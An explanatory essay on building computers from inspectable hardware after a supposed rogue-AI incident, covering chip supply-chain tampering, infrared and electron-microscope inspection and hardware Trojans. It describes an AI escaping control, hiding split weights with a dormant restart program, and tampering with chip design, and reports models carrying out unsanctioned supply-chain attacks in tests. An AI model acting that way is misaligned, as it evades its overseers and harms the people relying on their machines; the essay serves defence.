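# Building computers from inspectable hardware: open silicon, old process nodes and discrete logic

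## Why chips may have to be replaced, and what makes hardware inspectable

Inspectable hardware is computer hardware whose construction a defender can compare with a known design, using tools the defender controls. Almost no hardware in ordinary use fits this definition. A modern processor packs billions of tiny electrical switches, called transistors, onto a piece of silicon about the size of a fingernail. A plastic shell or a blank silvery surface hides the circuit, so the buyer mostly relies on the label. The engineers who have tried to make hardware easier to inspect were thinking of human opponents such as spies, counterfeiters and dishonest suppliers. A few writers on AI risk have recently described a worse case, in which an AI system escapes human control and a very large number of computers become suspect at once.

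The case for replacing chips starts from a scenario in which an AI has had access to networks for weeks or months. It has also had access to firmware, the software stored inside a device that starts before the operating system, and perhaps to the companies that design and manufacture chips. People then regain some control by shutting down data centres and cutting connections, but copies of the AI may still be running. The natural next step is to wipe the remaining machines and reinstall clean software.

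Reinstalling the operating system leaves the layers beneath it in place. In slides from 2022, the firmware developer Minnich listed what those layers contain on an ordinary PC: network software, disk drivers, web servers, the user's passwords, and the means to rewrite the whole machine while it is powered off. CosmicStrand, malicious firmware that researchers described the same year, survives a fresh installation of the operating system. A technician with outside equipment and a clean copy of the firmware can still overwrite it. But nobody can patch out a hardware Trojan, which is a malicious change to a chip's circuit made during design, manufacture or transport. The owner has to replace the chip with one from somewhere the AI did not reach.

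### What AI systems have done so far

Breaking into networks is the well-documented part. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

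Other tests support this, with limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model succeeded 39% of the time on "Hard" attacks against real software and hardware, and never on "Elite" ones. AISI also found that, in simulations, the model carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In software security, a supply-chain attack usually means hiding malicious code in a component that other people will install.

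To alter a chip, an AI that has broken into a company network would still have to find the design files, work out a change that gives it some later advantage, and get the change past engineers who simulate, test and measure the result. AISI's network test did not cover any of these steps, so tampering with chip production remains a supposition. It is still reasonable to plan for, since chip designers and chip factories use company networks too.

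Few writers have discussed how people would rebuild their hardware after a rogue AI incident. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) comes closest, and it distinguishes containing a rogue AI from getting rid of it. A contained AI might already have split its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) across thousands of consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the model once people relax their precautions. This would not require a hardware Trojan. Gruetzemacher judges that replacing the network and computing infrastructure would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but that people are unlikely to do it unless the damage had come close to existential. The paper leaves open where clean replacements would come from, and new machines might be no better than the old ones if the AI had reached the chip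 factories.

Related work mostly deals with earlier stages. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) weighed three emergency measures: nuclear detonations in space whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools that would hunt the rogue AI. None looked reliable, and the pulse could also cause a shortage of machines by crippling computers that people need to fight back. Arms control researchers also face the problem of trusting hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre that rival states could all trust, and finds that they would need confidence in every supplier along the chip supply chain, from Nvidia to the memory makers. Building that confidence may take years of joint work.

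### From source code to a chip in the hand

More people and machines touch a chip than one might expect. *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, describes most of the steps, in order. One example is a small processor that one firm designs and another manufactures.

Designers first write RTL (register-transfer level) code, which describes what a digital chip does in each clock cycle. One line might turn a signal F off when A and B are both on or C and D are both on, and turn it on otherwise. Anyone who can edit this code can change the processor, including the firm's engineers, an intruder on its file server, and outside companies that license ready-made blocks to it, such as memory controllers. The firm is often not allowed to publish the source code for those blocks. A few added lines could let an ordinary program read protected memory after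 a rare sequence of inputs.

Software next translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The line about F becomes a single standard cell, a ready-made layout of one logic gate or storage element that designers repeat many times across a chip. This cell typically has eight transistors. An attacker could also target the translation software. According to EEJournal (2017), a program that generates tens of millions of gates could easily hide a back door among them, and the same three companies make both the translation software and the tools for catching the back door. The article rejects the idea of such a conspiracy. That seems right for human plotters, because too many insiders would have to keep quiet for too long, but an AI that had broken into the vendors' systems might not need any insiders.

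More software then places the cells and draws the wires between them. This produces the layout file (in a format called GDSII), a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. Drawing it requires the process design kit (PDK), which contains the factory's rules, device models and standard cells. The factory therefore supplies data to the designer before the designer sends back a layout, and a malicious change to one standard cell would be copied everywhere the design uses that cell.

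The layout file goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other people's designs. The foundry or a specialist supplier turns the layout into a mask set, the patterned plates used to print the chip's layers onto a wafer. The wafer is a thin disc of silicon that holds many copies of the chip. Someone who edits a mask changes the chip without changing the designer's files. Mask editing is an ordinary skill in the industry. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer who has edited masks himself, writes in *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* on his blog, bunnie studios, that chips are "surprisingly malleable" even after the design has gone to the factory.

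The factory's staff, or whoever controls its machines, have further ways to tamper with a chip when the wafer is printed, and some leave hardly any trace in the shapes on the chip. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) cites a design for a hardware Trojan that alters only the doping, the traces of other elements that set how each transistor conducts. Most forms of inspection would miss it. Chips with larger features are easier to inspect. Engineers call a generation of chip manufacturing a process node and name it by a length, such as 130 nanometres (nm). A larger number means an older process with larger features.

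The wafer then goes out for cutting, packaging and testing. Flashbots counts as many as ten parties that may have access to the chip during these steps. Any of them could swap the chip for a different one, and a dishonest tester could pass a bad one. If someone generates a chip's secret key outside the chip and then loads it in, that person can also keep a copy, and inspecting the chip under a microscope won't reveal it.

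Couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers all handle the finished product during delivery and could tamper with it. An even cheaper method, described by bunnie studios, is to buy a device, tamper with it and return it to the shop in its box for the next customer. Labels give little protection. When Huang dissolved the casings of a batch of memory cards sold under the same brand and capacity, he found many different chips inside.

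### Why publishing the design does not settle it

Building an open-source laptop convinced Huang that the common response of publishing everything, as open-source programmers do, does not work for chips. He considers open hardware exactly as trustworthy as closed hardware, in that he has no inherent reason to trust either.

He argues that users can't verify hardware the way they can verify software, which is with a hash. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string. Experts can review a program once and publish its hash, and users can then quickly confirm that their copy is the one the experts reviewed. Almost none of the Linux kernel's users have read its more than 25 million lines, but they can check their copy this way. No equivalent calculation exists for a chip. A processor's full published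 mask set shows what the chip should contain, but its owner has no practical way to confirm that the chip matches. The software check also depends on the hardware, because a malicious chip can report the hash the user expects.

Open designs are still worth having because, as Flashbots points out, a defender needs something to compare the chips against. With a hundred chips and an excellent microscope but no drawing, a defender can find a chip that differs from the others, but can't detect a hardware Trojan that all hundred share. Detecting it requires a reference that the defender can trace back to readable RTL, which means the layout file together with the PDK. A published design is therefore necessary for a thorough inspection, but someone still has to inspect the chips.

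Chips are harder than programs to check right before use. A computer can check a program's hash immediately before running it, which leaves an attacker almost no chance to change the program in between. A scanning electron microscope (SEM) resolves nanometre features, but the operator has to take the chip apart, so the inspected chip can't go into the computer. One X-ray technique can map a chip's wiring without destroying it, but the X-ray source fills a building, and unless the owner carries the chip there and back, strangers handle it after the check as well as before. Huang calls this the "evil courier" problem, and it was part of his reason for developing infra-red, in-situ inspection (IRIS), which photographs a mounted chip through its silicon back without damaging it.

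A still-active AI would make inspection even less reliable. The microscope's controls, the software that stitches its images together and the comparison with the layout file all run on the kind of computer under suspicion. A compromised computer could show the operator a picture of a clean chip. This is why the definition of inspectable hardware requires tools the defender controls.

### Trust based on evidence

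Huang's alternative is to design the machine so that it can be checked. In his Betrusted project, this means having an "evidence-based reason to trust" a device instead of taking a vendor's word. The bunnie studios post gives three principles for designing this way.

Huang's first principle is that complexity makes hardware harder to verify. Hardware can't be checked with a hash, so people have to inspect it by eye, and any tool that automates the inspection must itself be verified. The second is to check whole devices, because even a perfect processor does little good if the keyboard records what the user types. The third is that users should be able to check a device themselves and then seal it, so that they need not inspect it again every time it leaves their sight. Huang proposes that users who lack the skill have a trusted acquaintance do it, ideally someone no more than two steps away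 in their social circle.

Huang chose parts that users can inspect themselves. The keyboard consists of switches and wires, and the user can pull it out and hold it up to a light. The screen is a black-and-white panel whose transistors are large enough to see with a cheap USB microscope, and there are too few of them to hide much of an attack. This simplicity limits the device to encrypted chat, voice calls, login codes and digital currency, and it cannot browse the web. Huang and his colleagues later turned the idea into a working handheld, the Precursor.

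Huang was trying to protect one person's secrets. A society recovering from an AI attack would care more about things like correct arithmetic in a bank or a water pump that its operator can control, so sealing a device against a thief who wants its keys matters less. The principle about users also looks too strict for a hospital or a power company, which would sensibly rely on a specialist laboratory. But the first two principles still apply almost unchanged, and the warning about automated tools becomes more serious, because the enemy in Huang's setting was probably not also inside the user's other computers.

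### Three grades of adversary

How much inspection is enough depends on who did the tampering, and it helps to fix three cases.

A *transit adversary* swaps or adds parts between the factory and the user. The genuine chips are sound, but the user may receive something else. An AI would have to hire or deceive people to do this, or alter shipping records so that the wrong box arrives. A fairly coarse image of the chip will often reveal the swap if the defender has a known-good chip to compare it with.

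A *design adversary* alters the design files, the software that processes them, or the masks. The design stage is the most natural target for an AI because nearly all of the work happens on computers. Every chip made from the altered files or masks carries the same change, so comparing chips with one another won't reveal it, but the defender can learn a good deal about the rest by destroying a few under an SEM. If the adversary edited a mask, the chip won't match the layout file. An edit to the RTL is harder to catch because the chip and the layout file will match and both will be wrong. The defender then needs a copy of the source from before the intrusion, or people who can read the source closely enough to spot the change.

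A *factory adversary* controls the whole factory, including its machine settings, measuring instruments and records. It can alter the doping. It can also alter only one chip in fifty, in which case cutting up a handful of samples reveals little about the rest. Among human opponents, only a government or the factory's owner could do this. An AI would have to sustain the attack through weeks of production without the staff noticing, and of the three cases this is the hardest for the attacker.

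A stronger adversary can usually do what a weaker one can. But an AI could not have tampered with the design or manufacture of a chip that left the factory years before the AI existed, so only the chip's handling since then is in doubt.

### Computing power and time

There are several ways to build computers that people can check. One is to make processors from open designs, often for RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may build a processor for without a licence. If the factory publishes its process design kit (PDK) without a secrecy agreement, the designers can release the layout file too. They can also use a shuttle, a shared production run in which many designs split the cost of one mask set. Other options for making chips are older production lines and foundries with government accreditation. A defender can avoid making new chips by using an FPGA (field-programmable gate array),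 a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture by loading a file called a bitstream. The right bitstream forms a working processor inside the FPGA, known as a soft core. The most extreme option is discrete logic, circuits that people wire from single transistors or from small chips holding a few gates each.

Two measures apply to all of these routes. The first is computing power, meaning how fast the machine runs, how much memory it can use and therefore which jobs it can take over. This depends largely on the process node. Flashbots estimates that making the same chip at 28 nm instead of 130 nm can mean a twentyfold difference in cost and a five- to tenfold difference in power and speed. The newest nodes are much further ahead. But current imaging struggles to resolve the small features that make these chips fast, so a defender who wants easier inspection usually has to accept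 slower machines.

The second measure is the time from the decision to build to the first useful machines. A route that uses parts already on hand can start the same day, while one that needs new masks has to wait for a factory and for someone to establish that the factory has not been compromised.

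## What light and infrared microscopes can show

An ordinary light microscope is the cheapest tool for checking a chip, and in one respect the safest, because the operator can look through an eyepiece with no computer in between for a hostile AI to tamper with. The size of the chip's features mostly determines what the operator can check. A microscope that shows every transistor in a processor from 1975 shows only coloured patches on a recent processor.

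### The resolution limit

Light spreads as it passes through a lens, so each point on a chip reaches the eye as a small blur. When two points sit too close together their blurs merge, and extra magnification only produces a bigger blur. *Sub-50 nm focusing of 405 nm laser by hemispherical silicon nanolens* (2020) gives the limit, which applies to printing chips as well as to looking at them, as

d = λ / (2 NA)

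where d is the smallest distance the lens can resolve and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA is the numerical aperture, which equals n sin θ. Here θ is half the angle of the cone of light that the lens takes in, and n is the refractive index of whatever fills the gap between lens and chip.

Air has a refractive index of 1, so a dry lens can't exceed an NA of 1, and the best ones reach about 0.95. Putting oil between the lens and the sample raises the limit. *Resolution enhancement in quantitative phase microscopy* (2025) explains that immersion improves resolution by a factor equal to the refractive index of the medium, which is about 1.5 for oil. Good oil lenses have an NA of about 1.4.

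Green light has a wavelength of about 550 nm, so a dry lens resolves 550 / (2 × 0.95), or about 290 nm, and an oil lens resolves 550 / (2 × 1.4), or about 200 nm. For infrared light at 1070 nm, the best dry lens (NA 0.95) resolves about 560 nm, and a lens with an NA of 0.4 resolves about 1,340 nm. All of these figures are best cases. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (Adato, Uyar and colleagues, 2016) uses a slightly stricter criterion, 0.61 λ/NA, which makes every figure about a fifth larger.

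Tracing a circuit requires distinguishing neighbouring wires, whose centres are usually at least twice the node's length apart. Counting gates is easier because a standard cell is much bigger than a wire. Huang puts the height of a typical cell on a 28 nm process at 0.8 µm, nearly 30 times the node's length, and in most cell libraries the height is between 20 and 30 times that length. The table's entries are estimates based on these rules of thumb, except those for visible light at 8 µm and infrared at 130 nm and 22 nm, where people have photographed chips.

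| Node | Typical cell height | Visible light, with the chip opened and stripped layer by layer | Infrared, through the back of an intact chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 µm | no standard cells | full circuit | transistors and lowest wires |
| 1 µm | 20–30 µm | full circuit | gates and lowest wires |
| 350 nm | 7–10 µm | full circuit, with a strong lens | gate outlines |
| 180 nm | 4–5 µm | borderline, and only with an oil lens | gate outlines |
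| 130 nm | 3–4 µm | gate outlines | gate outlines |
| 22 nm | about 0.5 µm | blocks only | blocks, and a rough ceiling on the number of gates |

In theory, an oil-immersion lens should separate the wires at 180 nm and even at 130 nm. But contrast fades as the spacing approaches the resolution limit, and someone tracing thousands of wires by eye would make mistakes well before the wires blurred together completely.

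Gate outlines can still help reveal hardware Trojans. *Hardware Trojan Horses in Cryptographic IP Cores* compares optical microscope pictures of finished chips with the layout file, and finds this medium-cost method effective when the foundry has redone the placement of the cells or the wiring between them. An attacker may have to move existing gates to make room for extra ones. A Trojan that fits into a gap without changing the existing layout is harder to detect this way.

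Metal also blocks visible light. The top of a modern chip often carries a grid of power wiring that hides the logic underneath. To see a lower layer, the operator has to etch or polish away everything above it, photograph the exposed surface, and repeat. This destroys the chip, so the defender can only check samples. If an adversary at the factory has altered one chip in fifty, a sample of ten has only about an 18% chance of including an altered one.

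### A complete circuit from photographs

The best-known example of recovering a whole processor this way is the Visual 6502 project. The 6502 went on sale in 1975 and ran the Apple II and the Atari 2600. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) proposes it as a processor that rival states could both trust, and describes it as an 8-micron chip measuring 3.9 by 4.3 mm. The 6502's designers drew the layout by hand on drafting boards, and no digital copy was available. James, Silverman and Silverman rebuilt the circuit from the chip itself (*Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, 2010).

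The photographers first squirted hot sulphuric acid onto the package to expose the silicon. They photographed the surface through a microscope, moving the chip a little between shots, and joined 72 pictures into one image of about 18,000 by 19,000 pixels. As NESdev Wiki's *Photos of MOS 6502D* recounts, they then stripped off the metal and the polysilicon, the layer of silicon wiring that forms the transistors' control electrodes, to expose the conductive regions of the silicon base. They photographed those regions and lined up the second image with the first.

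The project's members then drew polygons over the pictures to mark every conductive region, polysilicon wire, metal wire and contact between layers. A transistor exists wherever a polysilicon wire crosses a conductive region, and two layers are connected wherever they meet at a contact. Software applied these geometric rules to the whole drawing and produced a netlist that a simulator could run, without anyone having to specify what the processor's instructions do.

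James and colleagues found only eight errors among more than 20,000 components, and corrected them as they went. According to the slides from their talk, they also traced the Atari's video chip in the same way, connected the two simulated chips, and ran *Space Invaders* on the result. Few wiring mistakes could survive that test, though one in a rarely used part of the processor could.

Drawing the 6502, which has 3,510 transistors according to the slides, took only from 11 November to 12 December 2009. The simulated chip started up properly two weeks later, and verification continued until May 2010. At the same pace, a chip with a million transistors would take more than 20 years to draw. Higher magnification also adds work because each photograph covers less of the chip. The 6502 would have needed 1,800 photographs at 50× and 7,200 at 100×. For anything much larger than an early microprocessor,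 the defender therefore needs a computer to compare the photographs with a layout file, and loses the safety of checking the chip directly through the eyepiece.

A Trojan present in every 6502 would also appear in the Visual 6502 circuit, so to find it, a person would have to notice that some transistors served no legitimate purpose. It is reasonable to expect that someone would, because the chip has only a few thousand transistors and many enthusiasts study them.

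### Photographing a chip through its back

IRIS, Huang's infra-red method for inspecting a chip on its circuit board, depends on wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nm, where some light passes through the chip and an ordinary camera can still detect part of it. Silicon blocks most light at shorter wavelengths and is transparent at longer ones. Ordinary camera sensors are also made of silicon and detect light by absorbing it, so they stop detecting light at about the wavelength where the chip becomes transparent.

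Huang estimates that at 1,000 nm a sensor has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity, and that 0.3 mm of silicon passes about a tenth of the light, so the infrared image is roughly a hundred times fainter than one in visible light. A stronger lamp and an exposure of several seconds compensate for this.

The equipment is simple. Camera makers fit a filter to block infrared, which spoils the colours in ordinary photographs, so the user removes the filter or buys a camera without one. Huang's first setup, inspired by a laser-scanning instrument that costs about a million dollars, lit the chip with a pair of 1070 nm LEDs. The light enters through the back of the silicon, reflects off the metal layer nearest the transistors, and returns through the silicon to the camera.

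The back of the chip has to be exposed, which rules out chips inside moulded plastic. Two common types of package mount the chip face down and leave its back exposed. In wafer-level chip-scale packages, common in phones, the manufacturer solders the bare silicon onto the board. Many high-performance processors use the other type, flip-chip packages.

Huang's sharpest early picture had a resolution of about 1.13 µm per pixel, close to the limit for the light he was using. It showed a 55 nm chip, on which a typical gate would be little more than one pixel tall and two wide. A better camera would not help much. Huang's later machine records 4.7 pixels per micron at 10× magnification, according to bunnie studios, and those pixels are already smaller than the finest detail the light can resolve.

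That machine moves a microscope over the chip automatically, and bunnie studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* reports that it images whole chips in minutes. According to bunnie studios' *Archive for the ‘IRIS’ Category*, each picture covers a patch 0.8 mm wide, so a chip of a couple of dozen square millimetres takes a few hundred overlapping pictures. Huang's plan is for a few people with good machines to publish reference images, which everyone else can compare with their own chips using cheaper equipment. Becker (2025), in *Open-IRIS*, built an automated version for less than $1,000. With its stronger lens it resolved 3.47 µm, which is well short of the theoretical limit. That is coarse for counting gates at 130 nm but fine enough to recognise a memory block.

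### What the infrared image can count

At the largest scale, a defender can use IRIS to count a chip's main parts, such as its connection pads, memory blocks, oscillators and processor cores. This is enough to expose most counterfeits and substitutions, so it works well against a transit adversary. The defender can also check every chip instead of a sample, which makes it harder for a factory adversary to avoid detection by altering only a few.

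How precisely a chip's gates can be counted depends on the process node. Huang photographed a processor on a 130 nm chip and overlaid a drawing from the design files. The cells lined up well enough that a full count of the chip's gates looked feasible, although the software to automate the count was unfinished. On a 22 nm chip, where a gate can be a few pixels across, he judged that IRIS could put an upper limit on the number of gates, to within a couple of dozen extra flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit). The comparison somewhat understates what IRIS can do at 22 nm, because the 130 nm chip had a mirror-polished back and the 22 nm chip had a rougher, ground one.

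Grinding marks on the back of a chip can reflect bright streaks over the circuit. bunnie studios' *Designing The Light Source for IRIS* describes half an hour of nudging a chip with tweezers to avoid them. The angle of the light also changes which features appear, so Huang built a lamp that swings around the chip. He hopes that the way the brightness varies with angle will help identify gates too small to see directly. Intel appears to use heavily doped wafers, which scatter the light, and bunnie studios' *A 2-Axis, Multihead Light Positioner* suggests using a 1064 nm laser to see through them. Buyers who want to inspect their chips should order polished, lightly doped silicon.

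A small silicon lens pressed against the back of the chip can resolve details below the one-micron limit. It works like oil immersion, but with a refractive index of 3.5. According to Adato and colleagues, such lenses have reached resolutions of 100 to 150 nm, but they image only a small area at a time. Sampling a square centimetre on a 10 nm grid takes 10¹² measurements, or more than eleven days at a million measurements a second.

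Adato and colleagues propose identifying each gate by how strongly it reflects light of different wavelengths and polarisations, without seeing its wires. In their simulations of a 45 nm cell library, about five such measurements per gate were enough to distinguish gates with nearly 90% accuracy, and the measurements would be fast enough to cover a whole chip in a few minutes. But on a chip with a million gates, 90% accuracy means about 100,000 wrong labels, so the method would need to be far more accurate to find a small Trojan, such as a few swapped gates.

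### Making a faked self-test too big to hide

Huang wants to combine IRIS with tests that the chip runs on itself, which can reveal wiring that IRIS can't see. Most chips already contain a scan chain, a test path that links the flip-flops into one or more long lines. The tester shifts in a pattern of ones and zeros, lets the logic run, and shifts out the result. With enough patterns, the results show which logic lies between the flip-flops.

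The weakness is that the test relies on results from the chip itself. A Trojan can include an unmodified copy of the logic it replaced, detect when a test is running, and switch to that copy so that every result is correct.

Huang argues that a designer can make this trick take up too much space to stay hidden. The self-test should calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on all the data fed into it, from values produced both in normal operation and during the test. A Trojan alters normal operation, so to fake the checksum it must also store the values an unaltered chip would have produced. Each stored bit takes a flip-flop and a handful of gates, so the fake grows as the test accumulates state. The designer can keep adding state until any reliable fake would be large enough to see with IRIS.

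In 2023 Huang estimated that a 28 nm chip would need only a few bits of state, because the extra logic would change several square microns of the image. His later work on real chips suggests this was optimistic. If IRIS can miss a couple of dozen flip-flops at 22 nm, the test has to force the attacker to add more than that. bunnie studios proposes splitting the scan chain into several segments and feeding them patterns that can't be predicted from one another. At 130 nm a plain scan chain may be enough, since individual gates are visible. The most advanced chips might need tests that force a fake to use hundreds of gates.

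The attacker could also scatter the extra gates across the chip so that no single area looked wrong. Running the test at high speed or measuring the delay along each path makes this harder, because signals take time to travel to distant gates and back.

This is a good argument, and it avoids the circularity of a chip testing itself. But Huang would like a mathematical guarantee of how much extra logic a given test forces on an attacker, and he didn't have one when he described the scheme. An expert's estimate may be enough against human attackers, because designing an unusually compact fake is slow and expensive. An AI that is good at circuit design could search for smaller fakes than any the defender had thought of, so the lack of a proof matters more against an AI attacker.

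### Limiting hidden memory

Memory is easier to inspect with infrared because it comes in large, regular blocks. It is also important to check, because a carefully designed computer overwrites its memory at startup to remove hostile code, but this would miss any hidden memory. bunnie studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) explains how a designer could add a few kilobytes that stay switched off until a program writes the right sequence of values to a particular location. The extra memory would not change the size of the chip, its effect on power use would be indistinguishable from normal manufacturing variation, and software would have almost no chance of guessing the sequence.

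An infrared photograph can reveal an entire extra memory block on a chip. Huang examined the Baochip-1x, a 22 nm chip with partly published source code, and found that the number of memory blocks on the silicon matched the number in the source. Even the smallest block is far larger than the finest detail a basic home setup can resolve, so an extra one would stand out.

An attacker might instead try to enlarge an existing memory block. The storage cells are too small to see, but the circuits that read and write them are visible. In the Baochip-1x, one block of 1,024 32-bit words has 32 of these circuits along its edge, 16 on each side. Each circuit serves four columns of cells, which makes it wide enough to count. An attacker who widened the block would have to add more of these circuits, which would be visible too.

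Extra rows are harder to spot than extra columns, because the image doesn't resolve individual rows. Huang infers the number of rows by matching the visible columns against the list of memory types in the source code. Someone who can only edit the design files must use memory blocks that the factory approves. A 1,024-word block already uses every combination of its address lines, so expanding it to 1,028 words requires another level of address circuitry, which noticeably changes the block's size. An adversary at the factory could make a custom block with one additional row. Huang thinks infrared would definitely reveal this on an older node and probably at 22 nm, but he can't rule out a version small enough to go undetected.

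Inspection therefore reduces the memory an attacker could hide in the chip from several kilobytes to, at most, a few dozen bytes. This is useful to a defender worried about AI, because several kilobytes could hold a program that waits for a signal and then takes over the machine. A few dozen bytes could hold a copied secret key, but the attacker would still need somewhere to put the logic that uses it. The weights of a capable AI model take up many gigabytes, so they could not fit in either amount of memory.

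The detailed images used for this analysis came from an expensive laser microscope working at 1.3 µm. A homemade IRIS setup resolves many of the same details, though with less clarity and contrast. A hobbyist can count the blocks, but checking the rows and columns inside them may require a laboratory.

### What IRIS cannot rule out

The newest high-end processors increasingly carry their power wiring on the back of the silicon, where it blocks the light and makes this kind of inspection impossible. Huang knows of no reliable check for these chips apart from X-ray ptychography, which needs an X-ray source the size of a building. He advises leaving them unverified and moving secret keys and encryption to a separate, older-style chip that people can inspect.

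Even in chips that IRIS can image, a small enough addition may go unnoticed. Adam Joseph, a reader of bunnie studios, suggested drawing a design at two or four times its normal size on a 180 nm production line. The chip would run more slowly, but every legitimate gate would be easy to see and anything smaller would be suspicious. Huang replied that an attacker could still add a few gates of the minimum size. Joseph then suggested filling the unused areas of the lowest metal layer with dummy shapes, which would leave no room to connect such gates. Nobody appears to have built a chip this way, but it would cost a defender with modest speed requirements very little to try.

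Rewiring is a more basic problem because it may add no gates. IRIS images mainly the lowest layer of metal, and the connections between gates run mostly through the layers above it. Commercial chips also contain spare gates, which let manufacturers fix bugs by changing only two or three masks. An attacker can use them in the same way, and the infrared image would look almost the same. Connecting the spare gates to the scan chain allows the self-test to detect their use, but the defender is then relying on the test rather than the image. The image doesn't show changes to the doping of existing transistors either.

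Huang also hopes that routine inspection will discourage attackers. A spy agency that has spent tens of millions of dollars on a way to plant Trojans would not want a hobbyist with a modified camera to expose it, so even a handful of people checking their chips might persuade the agency to pick another target. The same would hold for an AI that still had to avoid suspicion. Once people know about the AI and are fighting it, it has much less to lose from being caught, and defenders would have to inspect every important chip instead of relying on a few volunteers to deter it.

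## Comparing a chip with its design under electron microscopes and X-rays

A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across a surface and records how many scatter back from each point. It can show the individual gates that infrared blurs together on newer chips. But the beam only reaches material close to the surface, so the operator has to take the chip apart.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) is the most useful public test of this kind of inspection. It assumes that the designers' layout file was clean and that any tampering happened later, during manufacture or transport. The method can therefore expose an edited mask, or an edited layout file if the defender still has the original, but it cannot expose malicious RTL.

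### Checking every cell from the back

One half of the group, the red team, made small changes for the other half, the blue team, to find. Nobody can rewire a finished chip, so team member Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips and still had the layout files, altered the files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). The blue team's task was the same, because it only had to find where the chip and the file differed.

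The four chips were made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, and each design had ten changes. According to the published dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, four of the ten involved filler cells, which fill the gaps between gates and do no logic. These four made it look as if someone had replaced filler with a working gate on the chip. The other six made it look as if someone had swapped one gate for another of the same size.

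Puschner and colleagues' blue team worked from the back of the chip, where only silicon covers the transistors, so they didn't have to remove the metal wiring layer by layer. They ground away most of the silicon with a computer-controlled milling machine, then dissolved the rest with choline hydroxide to expose the underside of the standard cells. They took several thousand SEM pictures, each overlapping its neighbours by 10%, and used a program to stitch them together.

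The stitched picture was mirrored, because it was taken from the back, and it was also rotated. Small stitching errors had made it slightly trapezoidal, so the team had to correct the perspective as well as shift and scale the picture to line it up with the layout file. The layout file gave the position and type of every cell, so the software could then cut out a small picture of each one.

The software then checked filler cells for vias, the small metal plugs that connect one layer to the next and show up as bright dots. Gates contain vias but filler cells don't, so dots in a filler cell suggest an added gate. For every other cell, the software compared the picture with a reference picture of a cell with the same label. If the two pictures differed too much, it compared their via patterns, and it flagged the cell if those differed too.

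The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, among 3,410,580 cells. All three misses were swapped gates on the 28 nm chip.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area inspected (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added gates found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped gates found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
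| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Imaging time per mm² (hours) | 16 | 12 | 50 | 37 |

There were 517 false alarms in total, few enough for a person to look through in a day or so. Dirt caused 161 of them. At 28 nm, a hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells, so the group recommends working in a clean room.

These are good results, but the sample is small. Even with all 30 changes found on the three older chips, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. The red team also placed its changes at random, while a real attacker would choose the changes that are hardest to see.

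Another weakness is that the method takes its reference picture of each cell from the chip under inspection. It would miss a standard cell that an attacker had corrupted in the factory's process design kit, because all the copies would match one another. A defender can close this gap by comparing the cells with the drawings in the kit and having someone check those drawings.

### Gates that look alike

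In an interview with COMPAMED, a medical technology trade fair, co-author Steffen Becker suggested that better software or a better microscope, which would cost millions, might catch the changes the team missed at 28 nm. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images to find out whether the microscope was why the team missed them.

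They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For each type of cell, their software took up to 50 examples from the chip, lined them up, and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dirt and noise. It then scored how closely two types of cell resembled each other:

similarity = matching vias / all distinct vias in the two cells

Two vias match if they lie within half the chip's minimum feature spacing of each other. One pair of cells had 16 distinct vias in total, of which 12 matched, so their similarity was 12/16, or 0.75. Two cells with a similarity of 1 have the same via pattern.

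This method uses better software but no new microscope. With it, Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 swapped gates, including the three that the first study had missed. False alarms on swapped gates fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm because the software misidentified bright flaws in those images as vias. The older method handles such flaws better, so it makes sense to run both.

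The same scores also show that in all four cell libraries, some gates with different functions look the same, or almost the same, from the back, and image cleaning cannot fix this. The 28 nm library has five pairs with identical via patterns, and the 90 and 40 nm libraries have one each. The 65 nm library has none, though its closest pair scores 0.97. In most of these pairs, one gate gives the opposite output to the other. Dorschel and colleagues showed in a design study that an attacker could use such pairs to change a processor in a way that breaks its security and that this kind of inspection would not detect.

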